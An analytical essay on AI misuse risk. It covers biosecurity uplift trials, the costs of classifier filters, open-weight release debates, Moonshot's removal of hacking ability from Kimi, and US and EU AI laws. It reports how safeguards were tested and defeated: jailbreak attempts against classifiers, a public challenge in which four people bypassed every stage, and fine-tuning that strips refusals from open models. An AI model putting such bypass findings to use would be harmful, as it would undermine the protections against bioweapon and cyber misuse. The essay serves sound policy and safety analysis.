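The first large trial found little benefit from AI assistance. OpenAI asked 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, to write about how to create a biological threat. Some had access to GPT-4, and the rest had only the internet. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, differences that could be due to chance.

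Newer models have overtaken that result, at least for written work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Claude Opus 4. The groups were small, but later studies also found gains. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without it.

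The largest and longest randomised trial of AI assistance with laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), followed 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the AI models of the time. They attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

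With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, but their data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than two and a half times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model; a careful hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from text.

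Written tests had suggested a much greater danger. In early 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on one set of practical virology problems, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what a beginner could do with such a model.

But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Beginners may also have been using the models badly. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than beginners who used them, so people could gain more by learning to use AI well. The trial is good evidence that AI did not give beginners the skills of a virologist in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether it will in 2027.

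Other reports are more alarming but hard to weigh. The Star recounts a New York Times article from April 2026 in which chatbots told scientists how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public. A scientist can judge whether such advice would work, but a beginner may not be able to. Nobody compared the answers with what the scientists could have found without AI.

### What the filters cost

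Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT's agent two months later. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models could enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, though neither had proved it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and use a separate program, called a classifier, to check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI uses a quick classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower, more thorough one to assess them. Staff can then investigate suspicious accounts, ban them or contact the police. These measures don't prevent misuse of a published model once someone has removed its safeguards.

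In early 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers against 10,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by 24%. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, four people got past every stage within a week.

A version described in January 2026 refused one in 2,000 ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs. Almost all of those refusals must be mistakes, because very few people ask for help with a biological weapon. The rate is still much lower than the one in 100 requests that the imaginary filter in the first section wrongly stopped.

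The filter burdens some users more than the average suggests. Someone asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet will probably never trigger it, but a scientist working on vaccines may trigger it every week. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer exceptions for approved researchers, much as they do for security testers. A large drug company can easily get approval, but a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Such laboratories often study the most dangerous diseases because their patients have them.

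### Skill, materials and small probabilities

Many sceptics accept that AI can write a good plan but doubt that this matters much. They argue that the main obstacles are getting the right materials and acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working beside someone who already has it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shows that even the Soviet and American weapons programmes struggled when they moved work between sites or lost experienced staff. Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve gas but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, they were the work of a specialist with decades of experience.

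This argument describes the past well, and the laboratory trial supports it, but it is less secure as a forecast. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, warn that laboratory automation and cheaper DNA are giving more people abilities that once belonged only to state programmes. A robot can carry out an experiment for someone who lacks the manual skill to do it. The sceptics' argument is also a good reason to screen DNA orders, since it implies that materials are harder to replace than advice.

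The main reply to the sceptics is that even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters if the attack could kill a great many people. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill a million people, AI without safeguards would make it one-tenth more likely, and filters would remove half of that increase. Suppose also that society values preventing a death at $10 million. Nobody knows the real numbers.

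| Yearly chance of an attack without AI | Extra expected deaths a year from AI | Expected deaths prevented by filters | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50 | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $5 million |

If AI companies handle 100 billion requests a year and wrongly refuse one in 2,000, they wrongly refuse 50 million requests. At a dollar each, these refusals cost $50 million, so the filters are clearly worthwhile in the first two rows and clearly not in the third. Some refusals cost more than a dollar. If one in 100 costs a researcher $500 of lost work, the total rises to about $300 million, which is still less than the benefit in the second row.

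So a sceptic can think an attack very unlikely and still support the filters. In this example, they are worth $50 million if they reduce the yearly chance of an attack by one in 200,000. In the second row, they reduce it by ten times that amount. To oppose the filters, the sceptic would have to believe that AI adds almost nothing to the danger, or that filters hardly ever stop anyone dangerous. The second belief isn't absurd, because a determined attacker may find a way past a filter or use another model.

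People can also abuse calculations like this to justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. A ban on teaching virology would pass the same test if its supporters left out the lives virologists save. It is safer to begin with controls that would still be worthwhile if the danger turned out to be much smaller than feared. Screening DNA orders is one such control because it burdens most customers very little.

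RAND Europe has applied this kind of reasoning to the proposed European rules. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) reports its estimate that compulsory screening would benefit society by €4.6 billion a year and avoid about €6 of losses for each euro spent, while voluntary measures would bring only €193 million a year. The exact figures are not very reliable, since they depend on how often attacks would otherwise happen. The large gap between the two approaches is more believable, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

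Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, since there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. She would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals. This would also help against natural outbreaks, so it is worth doing even if nobody ever attempts an attack, and it puts no burden on honest scientists. But it can't replace controls in advance, because it starts to save lives only after people have fallen ill. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's sequence, faster than any new vaccine before them. By then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people.

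## Open-weight AI models and the dispute over restricting release

The filters, logs and account bans that AI companies use against hackers and would-be poisoners work only while the company runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. The developer then can't see what people ask, refuse a request or close an account. It can fix a weakness in the next version, but nobody has to install that version, and removing the original file from its website doesn't delete the copies other people have saved. The developer's last chance to control what people do with the model is therefore when it decides whether to publish the weights.

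A developer can build limits into the model before publishing it, but users can tamper with them. Anderljung and Hazell cite Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Users of early versions could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Lawful users often benefit from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a phone app that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no signal, and speech models that a New Zealand broadcaster is building for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access for almost three weeks, which could not have happened to someone running a downloaded model.

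The largest open models can still be partly controlled after release because of their size. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Most users will have to rent computers or pay a company to host the model, and these providers can keep records and turn customers away. Anderljung and Hazell suggest extending the customer checks that cloud companies already make under American export rules. But Toner points out that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

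### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach overall scores that closed models have already achieved. By this measure, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla used other measures in September and put the gap at about four months.

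Open models seem to be somewhat further behind on hacking. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

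The danger can grow even if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays the same, because both keep improving. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports tests in which the models attacked simulated computer networks. On three new networks with stronger security measures, Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Mythos directly, but anyone has been able to download Kimi since November.

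### The hacking material Moonshot left out

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new Kimi model because it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models could do. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the announcement came amid growing fears that autonomous AI would accelerate hacking.

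Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 points with them, so Moonshot lost only about a sixth of the improvement.

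The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test a repair already has most of what it needs to exploit that mistake. Moonshot wanted a strong programming model, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot could not have removed much more of the hacking ability without making the model worse for ordinary customers.

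The improvement over K3 was also large by other measures. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that American and British government testers gave K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2% in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, NIST reported. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. Its main protection against misuse was therefore its low ability, and its successor largely lacks that protection.

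Moonshot's restraint also does little if other companies don't share it. A criminal who wants a slightly better hacking model than Kimi can download DeepSeek's. Still, the cuts seem to have made Kimi only slightly less useful to ordinary users, and they would be more effective if every publisher of open models made them.

### Whether removal lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a safeguard has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. Training a model to refuse requests does not withstand them well. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that a small amount of extra training could remove most of a model's refusals at trivial cost. Other researchers then developed methods meant to resist such tampering. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards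 for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack were often enough to defeat them.

Keeping material out of training from the beginning has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on data from which they had filtered out text about dangerous biology. The models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of that subject but equally well on unrelated tests. The safeguard also held up against further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who had found the right documents.

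That result is encouraging for biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts that a developer can identify and leave out. It is harder to apply to hacking, because the useful skill comes from ordinary code. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so leaving material out of the later training presumably could not erase what K3 had already learned.

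### The case for keeping some models closed

If limits inside a model are weak, the remaining choice is whether to publish it. Anderljung and Hazell, who support targeted restrictions on certain capabilities, favour structured access, in which people use the model through the developer's servers without receiving the weights. They also suggest that developers wait to publish a generative model until safeguards, such as tools for detecting its output, are ready.

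Their argument depends on the restriction being targeted, and refusing to publish a model's weights isn't targeted. A company running its own model can block one request in 2,000 and answer the others, but withholding the weights denies them to everyone, including hospitals that can't send their records elsewhere. Most ordinary users would probably be just as happy with a hosted version, so they lose less. Anderljung and Hazell also acknowledge that restricting academics' access could leave society understanding less about the most powerful models.

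The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts as destruction anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving the world economy for more than a decade. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

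After-the-fact enforcement would be hopeless against a black ball, and even good preventive policing would eventually fail. If ten people a year tried to use such a weapon and the police had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. Bostrom therefore considers what near-perfect prevention would require, such as a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of a plot. He does not recommend building this, and warns that it could make tyranny easier.

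The main objection to mass surveillance is that a government that could watch everyone could also identify anyone who organised against it, so a tyranny might become as permanent as the disaster the surveillance was meant to prevent. AI makes this danger less hypothetical by making surveillance cheap. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that American agencies can often buy personal data that they could not legally collect themselves. They used to have too few analysts to study ordinary people's data, but AI could give them the equivalent of millions of analysts.

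The premise that a black ball exists is also unproven. Known AI capabilities don't clearly qualify, since organisations can recover from most computer intrusions and a beginner with a chatbot still struggles in a laboratory. Past experience can't show whether one exists, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not have survived to study it. The argument is a good reason to test new models for extreme dangers before publishing them, but a poor reason to monitor everyone now, while the danger is speculative and the harm from such monitoring is well known.

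### What a delay is worth

Toner rejects permanent restriction for a different reason: it would stop working. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. Governments can monitor a handful of companies at the frontier, but not everyone who might reproduce last year's model.

Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. American export limits on encryption failed partly for a similar reason, since foreign companies could supply what American ones could not.

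A short delay can still be valuable, because it gives society time to adapt. Suppose that publishing a model would cause $200 million of damage a month until defenders had finished ten months of repairs. If the developer publishes at once, the damage comes to $2 billion. If it waits four months and defenders use that time, six months of repairs remain at release, and the damage falls to $1.2 billion. If defenders don't start until the model is public, the damage is still $2 billion but begins four months later.

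Toner's argument depends on defenders using the time well, and the evidence from software is discouraging. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, thousands of the reports of flaws Anthropic had sent to software maintainers were still unresolved, and a strong open-weight model might find some of the same flaws. Toner does not promise that the strategy will work, and would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic or political upheaval.

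Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put even less weight on restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect society to absorb AI gradually, over decades, as it did electricity. They argue that preventing its spread would require every capable developer in the world to cooperate, and would leave everyone dependent on systems run by a few companies, where one company's mistake could affect everybody. They would rather make attacks less damaging, mostly with defences outside the model. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same choice between protecting potential targets and limiting what attackers can do.

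British banks' success against impersonation scams supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a payment check works whatever model the fraudster used. The pair's expectation of gradual change is less reassuring, because if organisations are slow to adopt new technology, hospitals and small businesses will also be slow to adopt new defences. Criminals don't need purchasing approval and can try a new model on the day it appears, so they may adapt within weeks to a change that takes their victims years.

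Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and existing tools. This is a sensible way to judge a single release. By this standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro added little hacking risk, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher on Moonshot's test.

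But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every release can pass the test, even when the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. Governments could deal with this by also setting an absolute limit for a few extreme capabilities, such as enabling a beginner to make a contagious virus.

### Waiting for harm before making rules

Ball would rely mainly on markets, existing law and lawsuits, with new laws written after a harm appears and tailored to it. "We are usually wrong in our speculations," Ball told Mounk, and a law based on a wrong guess can prevent useful change for years. Ball's example is the European Union's AI Act, which barely addresses many of the things that now worry American voters.

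Lawmakers do guess badly about future misuse. The European ban on nudification tools came after the Grok episode, so lawmakers had seen the abuse and could define it narrowly. That supports Ball's approach where the first victims can recover, or where a later law can still restrict the product.

A published model does not meet the second of these conditions. If a legislature bans a dangerous hacking model six months after its release, thousands of people may already have copies, and the ban will mostly affect those willing to obey it. Lawsuits also restrain publishers of open-weight models less than they restrain OpenAI, because these publishers keep no logs of what users do with their own copies and may be in another country.

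Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects to regulating "AI" as one thing. Stout argues that the risk lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them, and would consider identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities and clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. Stout is sceptical of proposals to have licensed private firms certify whole AI systems, because developers would pay the firms that judged them, as banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Stout also wants defensive AI to spread widely and worries that a small group of certifiers would slow its spread.

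The advice to regulate capabilities fits the evidence well, because the case for restriction is much stronger for virus design than for writing emails. However, the proposed identity checks work only when customers use the developer's servers, and someone running a downloaded model never has to pass them. For open models, regulating capabilities means testing what the model can do before publication and deciding whether to remove an ability or withhold the weights. This is advance regulation, but much narrower than the kind Stout and Ball criticise.

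### Laws already in force

California and New York mostly require developers to be open about risks, while the European Union can also intervene against a model.

| Law | Before or at release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
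| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Duties close to California's | Report incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents; the European Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer |

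California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law counts letting other people copy or modify a model as deployment, so publishing the weights requires the same report as opening a chatbot to the public. A developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, but the state does not approve the model. Large developers must also say how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they remain free to publish those weights later.

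The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. As a result, neither state's law stops a developer from publishing dangerous weights if the developer follows its own plan and describes the risks honestly. Either state can fine a developer for a misleading report, but the fine would not retrieve weights that had already been published.

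The European Union exempts developers of open models from some technical paperwork if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

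According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Withdrawal could end access to a hosted model across Europe within a day, but for an open model it would remove only the official download and perhaps some hosted versions, not the copies on people's own machines. The duties that apply before release are therefore the most useful part of the law for open models.

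### The proposals in Congress

The US has no comparable federal law. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

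Of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies most on control in advance, because it alone would generally require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government its surest chance to examine open weights while it could still block their release. It would also impose the largest burden. A regulator that feared blame for a disaster might reject or delay safe models, and delays could hurt a small developer more than OpenAI or Google.

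Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its value for open models would depend on whether the government finished its evaluation and used its power to block release before the developer published the model's weights.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, combines prevention with liability after harm. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could notice a dangerous ability during development. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grew. After a harm, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This liability would help most when a model malfunctions. It is less clear that it would apply when a model did exactly what a criminal asked. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. At the pace the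 AI Security Institute measured, open models could have matched two or more further generations of today's closed models by then.

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

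A court hearing protects developers from a hasty or politically motivated order. The government's order to suspend Fable 5 shows why they might want that protection. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet before anyone has used the model. If a company announced that it would publish a model's weights on Friday, the government might have strong evidence that the model could help someone make a virus, but no evidence that anyone was about to try. By the time the government found evidence of a particular plot, the plotters could already have a copy of the weights.

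A court could instead ask whether the model has a specified dangerous ability and whether publication would make that ability permanently available. The government would still have to produce test results, which the developer could challenge in court. Such a rule would leave most open models unrestricted, but it could not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a similar model a few months later.
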